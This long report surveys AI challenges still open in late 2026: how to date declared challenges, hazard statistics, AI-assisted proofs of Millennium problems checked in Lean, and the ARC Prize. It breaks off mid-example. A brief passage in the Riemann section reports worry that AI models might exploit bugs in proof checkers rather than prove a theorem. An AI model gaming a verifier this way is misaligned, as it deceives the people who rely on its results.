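# Declared AI challenges still unmet in December 2026 and how long they have stood

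## What counts as an open AI challenge, and how to count its age

Since the 1950s, when artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research, people have been naming tasks that machines could not yet do. Beating the world chess champion was an early one. Others include proving an important theorem, driving a car anywhere a person could, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Some of these challenges were forecasts, and some carried prize money. By December 2026 machines have met many of them, while others remain open after decades. It takes some care to tell which are still open, because people worded many of the tasks loosely, and an old challenge can seem out of reach until just before a machine meets it.

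### A task, a condition and a judge

A declared challenge is a task that an identifiable person or body publicly named, on a known date, as something machines should do or could not do. A challenge is usable if it states the task and a success condition, and if someone can judge whether an attempt met that condition. Carnegie Mellon University's Fredkin Prize for computer chess met these requirements. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, from 1980 it offered $100,000 to the creator of the first computer to defeat the world champion under standard tournament conditions. Anyone who knew chess could judge whether a computer had done this.

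Many famous statements about AI are too vague to check. In the speech *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958), two of the field's founders, predicted that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. They gave no date for this, and Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it unclear what Simon meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often state forecasts of ten years or more too imprecisely to score. Attributions can also be disputed, as when a 1970 article in *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky denied having said it.

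A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test items with a score, is not a declared challenge until someone sets the score that counts as success. Even with a numerical target, people may disagree about whether a challenge has been met. In 1988 the computer scientist Raj Reddy set the field a list of thirty-year goals, including an accident-avoiding car that would cut the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90 percent. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, found that US deaths had fallen by 27 percent per head of population between 1988 and 2018, or by 51 percent per mile travelled. Both figures miss the target, but if one had reached it, people could have argued about which rate Reddy meant and what deserved the credit, since seat belts and airbags also reduced deaths.

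To count as a challenge, a claim of impossibility must name a particular task that no machine will ever do, so the claim that machines will never really think does not qualify. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems, that AI is impossible. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that his argument sets no limit on what an intelligent machine could do, so it is unclear how anyone would test it. They could extract only a weaker prediction, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs.

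A challenge is open if no machine has met the success condition as its author stated it, and met if one has. It is met in a narrower form if machines have managed it only with part of the task removed, or with help that the original statement did not allow. For example, if a challenge specified making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a robot that makes coffee in its own laboratory has met a narrower form of it. A challenge is disputed if informed people disagree about whether an attempt met the condition.

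Calling a challenge "met" does not imply that the system that met it is intelligent. Some early researchers wrongly believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human thought. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that solving a problem does not imply that general intelligence solved it. Someone who hoped for general intelligence may reasonably set a new task afterwards, but the old one still counts as met.

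### The chess forecast and its several ages

In his "visible future" speech, delivered in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Simon also made four forecasts that people can check, at least in part. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the wording. Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or related qualitative statements.

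The chess deadline passed in November 1967. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, when the forecast was 39 years old and 29 years overdue. Herbert Simon himself discussed the result that summer in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997).

A challenge's age depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* counted 17 years, from the founding of the Fredkin Prize. Reddy's 1988 list also included a champion chess machine, and counting from then gives nine years. Seirawan, a grandmaster, observed that chess has tested human minds for more than 1,400 years.

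That last figure is the age of the problem, while the others count from when someone challenged machines to solve it. The second kind of age is more useful here. It runs from the date a target was declared as a task for machines to December 2026, or to the date a machine met it. If a theorem defeated mathematicians for a century, no machine was working on it for most of that time, so most of the century is not evidence about machines. The age of the problem is no use at all for making coffee, which people find easy. Where several people declared similar tasks under different conditions, each declaration has its own age.

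Deep Blue may not have satisfied the 1957 wording, because its match against Kasparov was not for the official title. In an October mailing list post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) objected that Deep Blue would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a championship, because IBM had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. This is a fair point about what being champion means, but it doesn't apply to the Fredkin condition, which required only a win over the champion. The usual date of 1997 seems right for both if beating the champion is close enough to being the champion.

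The theorem forecast is harder to date because it depends on which theorems count as "important". Sullivan, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, the message that began the same exchange, pointed to a 1996 computer proof of a problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. That would make the forecast about 39 years old when met. But as late as 2021, Mani's article credited machines with only minor discoveries. The results of 2026 are much harder to dismiss. Physics World describes how an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had refuted the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture held that if a map moves points by polynomial formulas, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant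 has the same non-zero value everywhere, then no two points can land on the same spot. In the counterexample the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land together. So machines have met the theorem forecast, at an age of 39 or 68 years depending on how important the theorem has to be.

The music and psychology forecasts had no designated judge. Simon did not say which critics would have to approve the music, and in 1957 he could already cite one "competent judge" who found a computer's compositions interesting. Sullivan thought the psychology forecast was hard to assess because the field is diverse.

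### Why a long wait proves little

Hazard is the chance that machines will meet an open target within the next year. If 20 targets are open in January and machines meet 3 of them by December, the hazard for that year is 3 in 20, or 15 percent. The following year starts with 17 targets, so another 3 successes would make the hazard about 18 percent.

The fact that a target has stood for fifty years does not show that it is nearly impossible or that it is due to be met. In some processes, the chance of ending soon does not depend on age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of an excited atom with a known, constant decay rate. Learning that the atom has already lasted 15 minutes should not change anyone's estimate of how much longer it will last. Mathematical conjectures seem to behave a little like this. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures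 over time*, reported that the unresolved share of a set of conjectures from Wikipedia shrinks with a half-life of 117 years, which gives each open conjecture, young or old, a chance of roughly 0.6 percent of being resolved each year. The data end in 2020, though, so they mainly describe human mathematicians.

In other cases the hazard does appear to fall with age, but the individual targets may not be getting any harder. Ord (2023) explains how this happens in *The Lindy Effect*. If half of 100 targets are easy, with a hazard of 50 percent a year, and half are hard, with a hazard of 2 percent, machines meet about 26 in the first year. After five years about 47 targets remain, nearly all of them hard, and the group's hazard has fallen from 26 percent to under 4 percent, although no single target's hazard has changed. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007)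 recounts how engineers met the same effect in aircraft, where pooled failure records made equipment appear to fail less and less often, although each plane had its own steady failure rate.

Ord also shows that the pattern can hold even when every item's hazard is rising, as long as nobody knows how large each hazard is. An old target may therefore be closer to being met than ever, even if its age doesn't show it.

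The chess forecast shows that a target's age can be a very poor guide to how long it will remain unmet. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed the rule that Caves attacked, which predicts how long something will last from its present age alone. Applied in January 1997 to a chess target then 39 years old, the rule gives about a 2.5 percent chance that the target would be met within a year, and even odds that it would stand until 2036. The target was met that May. Caves objected that the rule ignores everything else known about the case, and people knew a great deal about the chess case.

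### Progress that raises the hazard

What they knew was how well the machines were playing. Partial progress is good evidence of a higher hazard when it passes four checks:

- there is a fixed measure;
- people repeat it under the same conditions;
- the scores are moving towards the threshold;
- the gap that remains is of the same kind as the part already closed.

In chess, earlier milestones measured progress toward beating the world champion. The Fredkin Prize had lower tiers for reaching master and international master strength, and the Chessprogramming wiki dates the second of these to 1989, when it went to the graduate students who built Deep Thought, Deep Blue's precursor. A world champion does the same thing as an international master, but better. Scientific American later called the road to Deep Blue's 1997 win "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Even so, a trend like this gives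 only a range of likely dates. Seirawan expected Kasparov to win easily and was stunned by the result, but he also thought a human defeat was inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007".

The fourth check is the easiest to forget. Results on a fixed measure can improve every year without bringing the goal any closer. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revives the old term "first-step fallacy" for mistaking such improvement for progress towards the goal, along with an analogy from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus. He said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

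Progress on open challenges falls into four classes. The scores below are invented, for a test with a pass mark of 90.

| Progress class | Scores, 2023 to 2026 | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress on a fixed measure | 41, 54, 66, 78 | Higher; a pass within a year or two is plausible |
| Sudden jump | 3, 4, 3, 61 | Higher, but one jump does not establish a rate |
| Only a narrower form met | Full task: 0, 0, 0, 0. Easier version: 35, 60, 82, 95 | Little change until scores on the full task move |
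| No measured trend | 20, no test, 45 on a different test, no test | Unknown |

Mani's article gives a real example of a narrower form. A program called Aristo scored above 90 percent on a New York school science exam, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, so the score did not measure how well it would read a diagram.

"Unknown" in the last row does not mean low, because partial progress toward a proof can't be scored. No measurement gave warning that the Jacobian conjecture was about to be settled. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* makes the similar point that progress toward AGI may be very hard to measure, yet the remaining step may be small once the missing insights arrive.

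### What the lists leave out

Estimating hazard (the chance that an open challenge is met in a given year) from a list of open challenges creates a selection problem, because the list omits every challenge that machines have already met. Suppose people declared 30 challenges in 1990 and machines have since met 24. A list of open challenges today would contain only the other six, each 36 years old. The list would be accurate, but it would still mislead readers into thinking that such challenges are rarely met.

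People also misremember past forecasts. They still quote Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser read the passage in context and found that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared six well-known public statements from before 1980 with a survey of 63 researchers from the early 1970s. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median survey answer was 50 years. People remember the bold public statements rather than the more cautious majority. Short-term forecasts also come due first, so they make up most of the failures known at any given time.

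The bias can also favour solved problems. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, but also that especially hard conjectures become more notable, which would have the opposite effect. The remedy is to fix the list in advance and keep every item on it, as forecasting surveys with set milestones do. Reddy's list, a small example, had six explicit goals. After three decades, Mani judged the chess machine complete and another goal mostly done, with partial progress on the other four. A list of only the goals still open in 2021 would have left out the chess machine.

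## Machine-checked proofs of famous mathematical conjectures

A famous open conjecture makes a good challenge for a machine because the task is exact and a computer can check the answer. Machines met this challenge several times in 2026. The summer's results arguably fulfilled Simon and Newell's 1957 theorem forecast. Between September and November, AI systems settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered one million dollars each in 2000. Grigori Perelman had already solved one, so four remain open, though one of those has been partly solved.

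### What a Lean proof establishes

The 2026 proofs depend on Lean, a formal language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who wrote the code or how messy it is.

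People still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the conjecture. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the code can misstate it. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. The obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement compiles without an error, though nobody could prove it.

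A mismatch in the other direction, where the formal statement is easier than the original, does more harm because the checker will accept a proof of it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code in about 38 of these cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

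Someone else also has to be able to run the code. In September, Anthropic used an internal model to translate the existing 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. The Xena blogger ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The translation completed Freek Wiedijk's 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

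A Lean check does not show whether anyone understands the argument. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), Terence Tao of UCLA compared AI proofs to gym machines that lift the weights for you, which do the work without making anyone stronger.

### Navier–Stokes with an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move by applying Newton's second law to a continuous medium. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly. If not, the speed somewhere in the fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity or blow-up. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blow-up.

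The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, smooth fluid motion with no external force always continues, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, motion can break down in these same two settings, and a proof may include a smooth external force on the fluid.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The total energy stays finite. The hard part was making the large terms in the equations cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth even as the speed grows without bound.

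OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents for about 50 hours, first settled the related question of whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no external force. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88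 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise it in Lean.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate of the cost as "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens (pieces of text) used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at that price.

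The researchers told separate groups of agents to attempt a proof or a disproof, chose which problem to concentrate on, and carried ideas from one group to another. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," OpenAI's Dan Roberts told the New York Times, in a report also carried by The Straits Times.

The mathematics also owed a lot to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who worked outside OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force. They stacked infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, so that the combined flow had a singularity. But the combined force was not smooth, so the result fell short of Clay's condition. The remaining step was to build a similar cascade of layers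 whose combined force was smooth.

### Priority, training data and the missing case

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been trying to do that for nearly a year with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They announced it late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. This was sooner than they wanted, but word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

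OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. The disagreement over data is harder to settle. The pair had kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions or given it access to them. According to Buckmaster, quoted in The Pioneer, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but concedes that its training may have drawn on anonymised records of the pair's sessions with its products. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) noticed that the first version of OpenAI's paper was a page shorter and did not cite Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

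None of this casts doubt on the theorem, but it does affect how far the 88 hours can be taken as the time a machine needs when it starts from the bare problem. OpenAI points out that its proofs differ a good deal from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that its agents solved the Euler problem without a force, while the pair had used one. This is some evidence that the work was independent. But OpenAI began because of a rumour about other people's progress, and mathematicians had already opened the route through a smooth force.

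*7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that critics have also complained that the force is a loophole. Many mathematicians are interested in the Navier–Stokes question mainly because they want to know what a fluid might do when left alone, and being able to choose any smooth force allows a lot of freedom. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* said that everything else rests on whether a forced blow-up satisfies Clay's formulation. It does satisfy the wording, because statement C allows a smooth force. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". But the critics are right that something was missing, since a blow-up under a force leaves statements A and B undecided.

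Hansen (2026) objects in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* on different grounds, arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. He argues more generally that translating ordinary mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. If he is right about this case, the Lean check does not support the written proof, which then needs human referees. A valid Lean proof of the correct statement would still establish the theorem, even if its argument differs from the written one.

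The unforced case followed on 20 November, when Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper arguing that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up even without a force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the method as one of the expected ones. Alpöge and Buckmaster built an approximate solution by computer that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then used rigorous error bounds to show that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao also links to a Lean formalization. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that they had not released the numerical calculation on which the proof depends, and according to 陳 it was still unpublished on 29 November. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check the whole proof. If it is correct, it refutes statement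 A and removes the complaint about a loophole.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, and the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He conjectured that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. If so, the primes are distributed about as evenly as possible. Hundreds of theorems assume the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that track the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

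According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), Alpöge proposed the initial strategy and then worked intensively with Claude for about six weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The announcement was four pages long, but the proof existed only as Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill 340,000 pages, too many for anyone to check by reading.

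Instead, people all over the world ran it. One day later the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests:

- **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it, before the proof existed, so nobody could have bent the statement to fit the proof.
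- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last test mattered more than it would have a year earlier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked, but he had just written a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof, and this checker accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification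 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped the conclusion in as an assumption. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but others repeated the main ones with their own tools.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the proof in three steps. The first and hardest uses deep results from number theory to show that certain sums over the primes stay below a bound close to √x throughout intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), for some arbitrarily large values of Y. The second shows that any zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums above that bound somewhere in those intervals, so no such zero exists. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to exclude zeros to the left.

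Mathematicians know the plan of the proof but are a long way from understanding the argument. Of the three results of 20 November, Tao ranked this one last by how well mathematicians had digested it. There has been some progress since. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports that outside checks also confirmed a second version of the proof, posted on 25 November, which has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

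The proof does not settle every old question about primes. Number theorists had not been able to derive either Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) or the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) from the generalized hypothesis.

On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. This disproof, too, passed verification in Lean. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the conjecture among the two big open problems in optimization.

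### A solved problem and an awarded prize

As of 4 December 2026, the Clay Institute had not awarded a prize for any of these proofs. Under its rules, an author must publish the solution in a peer-reviewed journal, and the mathematical community must then accept it for at least two years before the institute considers an award. A proof published in December 2026 could not win a prize before December 2028. In the only precedent, Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute offered him the million dollars in March 2010, but he declined.

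The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance". The institute expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous. It admits that it wrote its rules when computers mattered far less in mathematics, but it stands by the principles behind them, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". According to 陳, the institute had written in September that the Navier–Stokes problem appeared to be solved and that it would not rush the evaluation. OpenAI does not intend to claim that prize.

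AI systems working with people have twice met the challenge of proving a Millennium problem. No machine has met the challenge of winning a Millennium Prize, and under the rules none could have done so by now.

### The problems that remain open

It is hard to say how long the remaining problems have stood as challenges for machines, because the Clay Institute addressed its list to mathematicians. Counting from the list's publication gives 26 years, probably the longest fair figure. The shortest is three months, counting from 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had tried its model on every open problem on the list. The table uses 26 years.

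| Problem | Posed | Age of the problem | Age as a challenge | Status in late November 2026 | Progress class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | 1971 | 55 years | 26 years | Open | No measured trend |
| Yang–Mills mass gap | 1954 (the theory) | 72 years | 26 years | Open; existence half proved | Only a narrower form met |
| Hodge conjecture | 1950 | 76 years | 26 years | Open; partial results | Only a narrower form met |
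| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1965 | 61 years | 26 years | Open; partial results | Only a narrower form met |

**P versus NP** is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every yes-or-no problem for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. For example, a completed sudoku is quick to check, but filling in a very large one may take an enormous search. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve this fast, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution this fast. Most experts expect that the two classes are different, but a proof either way would count as a solution.

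P versus NP has the oldest connection with machines of any problem on the list. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel observed that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their work on yes-or-no questions entirely to machines. The letter was private and set nobody a task, so it does not make this a 70-year-old challenge.

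Nobody had claimed a solution by 29 November, according to 陳, but there had been a big advance in a related area. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of the problem, which concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For both, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the numbers together, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. The permanent is the plain sum, while the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, which makes it quick to compute. Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, written VP ≠ VNP.

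On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of this by Claude, and OpenAI released its own less than four hours later. Both came with Lean code, 73,000 lines from Anthropic and 440,000 from OpenAI. Aaronson (2026) gives both bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic showed that for an n×n table the circuit needs at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) operations, up to a constant in the exponent. That is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), which grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known method takes far more operations, about 2ⁿ. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

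This does not settle P versus NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that Valiant's circuits may only add and multiply, and must give the right formula whatever numbers go in. An ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, so it has many more possible shortcuts, and a proof that P ≠ NP would have to exclude them all. In *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, 张 (2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thinks the result goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, and Varun Kanade of Oxford, who thinks P versus NP will still need new methods.

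A month earlier OpenAI had published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. A standard hard problem in NP is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of short conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed to do this must grow exponentially with n. Its refutation means that for any exponential rate, however slow, some method solves the problem faster, but these methods may still take much longer than any fixed power of n. P and NP could therefore still be different, though this can no longer be shown by proving the hypothesis.

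**The Yang–Mills mass gap.** Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong force, which holds quarks together inside protons. Physicists calculate with it very successfully, but nobody had shown that the full quantum theory is mathematically well defined. The Clay problem is to construct the theory rigorously in four-dimensional spacetime and to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

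On 26 October OpenAI announced a Lean proof of the existence part. 陳 reports that a five-member panel, chosen by OpenAI and chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, accepted the proof on 9 November but admitted that they did not fully understand it. OpenAI had not published its 1,147-page written version by the end of November. The mass gap remains open, and the institute will pay only for both parts together.

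**The Hodge conjecture.** Geometers can describe a shape defined by polynomial equations by its topology, roughly the kinds of holes it has, or by the smaller polynomial shapes inside it. Each smaller shape leaves a trace in the topology that passes a certain test. W. V. D. Hodge conjectured in 1950 that anything in the topology that passes this test is a combination of such traces. The task is to prove this for all smooth projective shapes over the complex numbers, or to find a counterexample.

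OpenAI has published partial results. A full proof by AI would be harder to certify than the Riemann proof was. Xena found that merely stating the conjecture in Lean relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. Experts would have to read those lines before anyone could be sure which theorem the AI had proved.

**The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.** An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Some of these curves have finitely many solutions in fractions and others have infinitely many. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed, apart from a finite number of special ones, to generate all the others, so a curve of rank zero has finitely many solutions. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer found a pattern in computer calculations. They counted a curve's solutions in the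 remainders after division by each prime and combined the counts into a single function. The conjecture is that the rank equals the number of times this function vanishes at a particular point. A proof would connect the rank, which is hard to find, with the behavior of a function that a computer can work out.

Here too OpenAI has published partial results. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of a curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to the Quanta Magazine article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and it is still unknown whether ranks have a limit. Even finding a curve of rank 50 would not show that the conjecture holds for every curve, so the rising record barely changes the hazard.

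### Does one proof make the next more likely?

Between 2000 and the end of 2025, the seven Millennium problems were open for a combined total of roughly 160 years, and one was solved. That is a rate of about 0.6 percent per open problem per year, close to the rate for other conjectures in Bergal's data. In 2026, two of the remaining six were solved, or 33 percent.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the six problems are independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 78 percent. But even the bottom of that range is several times the old figure, and the clear reason for the change is that the models got much better.

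The problems differ widely, which the average does not show. The ones solved so far may have been those that existing methods could reach. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already brought the forced Navier–Stokes problem to within one difficult step of a solution. The unforced proof followed an expected path, and the Riemann proof, on Tao's first reading, seems to use the full power of a large body of modern number theory built over decades. If the solved problems were the more reachable ones, the four that remain are like the hard targets in Ord's mixed group, and the 2026 rate will overstate the rate in later years.

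However, the proof that VP ≠ VNP did not complete a nearly finished human programme. According to 新智元, the best lower bounds for general circuits had not improved since 1983. The successes also span fluid mechanics, number theory, complexity theory and quantum field theory, which would be odd if machines could only exploit one or two lucky openings. Failure also seems to be a poor guide to what happens even a few months later. OpenAI's agents did not solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list they were given on 1 September, but another company's model helped to prove it eleven weeks later.

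The hazard has probably risen for all four, but by very different amounts. The mass gap looks like the best candidate, since half of the problem is done. But the existence proof may reveal little about the lightest particle, and this is hard to judge while even the panel that accepted the proof does not fully understand it. For Hodge and for Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, much depends on whether the method behind the partial results extends to the general case. P versus NP probably has the lowest hazard if Kanade is right that it needs new methods, but Valiant's conjecture also needed new methods and was settled twice in one day.

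OpenAI's September run was almost a test of this, because one model worked on every open problem in the same week. But the researchers pulled agents off the other problems as soon as the Euler result looked promising, so the model failed on those without a full attempt. A second run with equal effort on each of the four problems, and with the failures published, would be much better evidence.

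## The ARC Prize and its hidden test sets

The ARC Prize is an annual contest in solving unfamiliar visual puzzles, with a numerical pass mark and test items that entrants never see. On 4 December 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, announced that four teams had passed a mark nobody had reached in the two previous contests. A larger prize, for a newer test, is still unclaimed.

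### Learning a rule from a few examples

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles in 2019 alongside a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. A program that has played millions of games of Go may be superhuman at Go and still be slow to learn anything else. In Chollet's view, intelligence depends on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The foundation similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

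To test this, Chollet needed tasks that nobody could practise for. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1, every puzzle has its own rule. *ARC-AGI 2025* (2026), a research review, describes the format. A solver sees two to four examples, usually three, of an input grid and the matching output grid, and must then produce the output for a new input. Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most, in which numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

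```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
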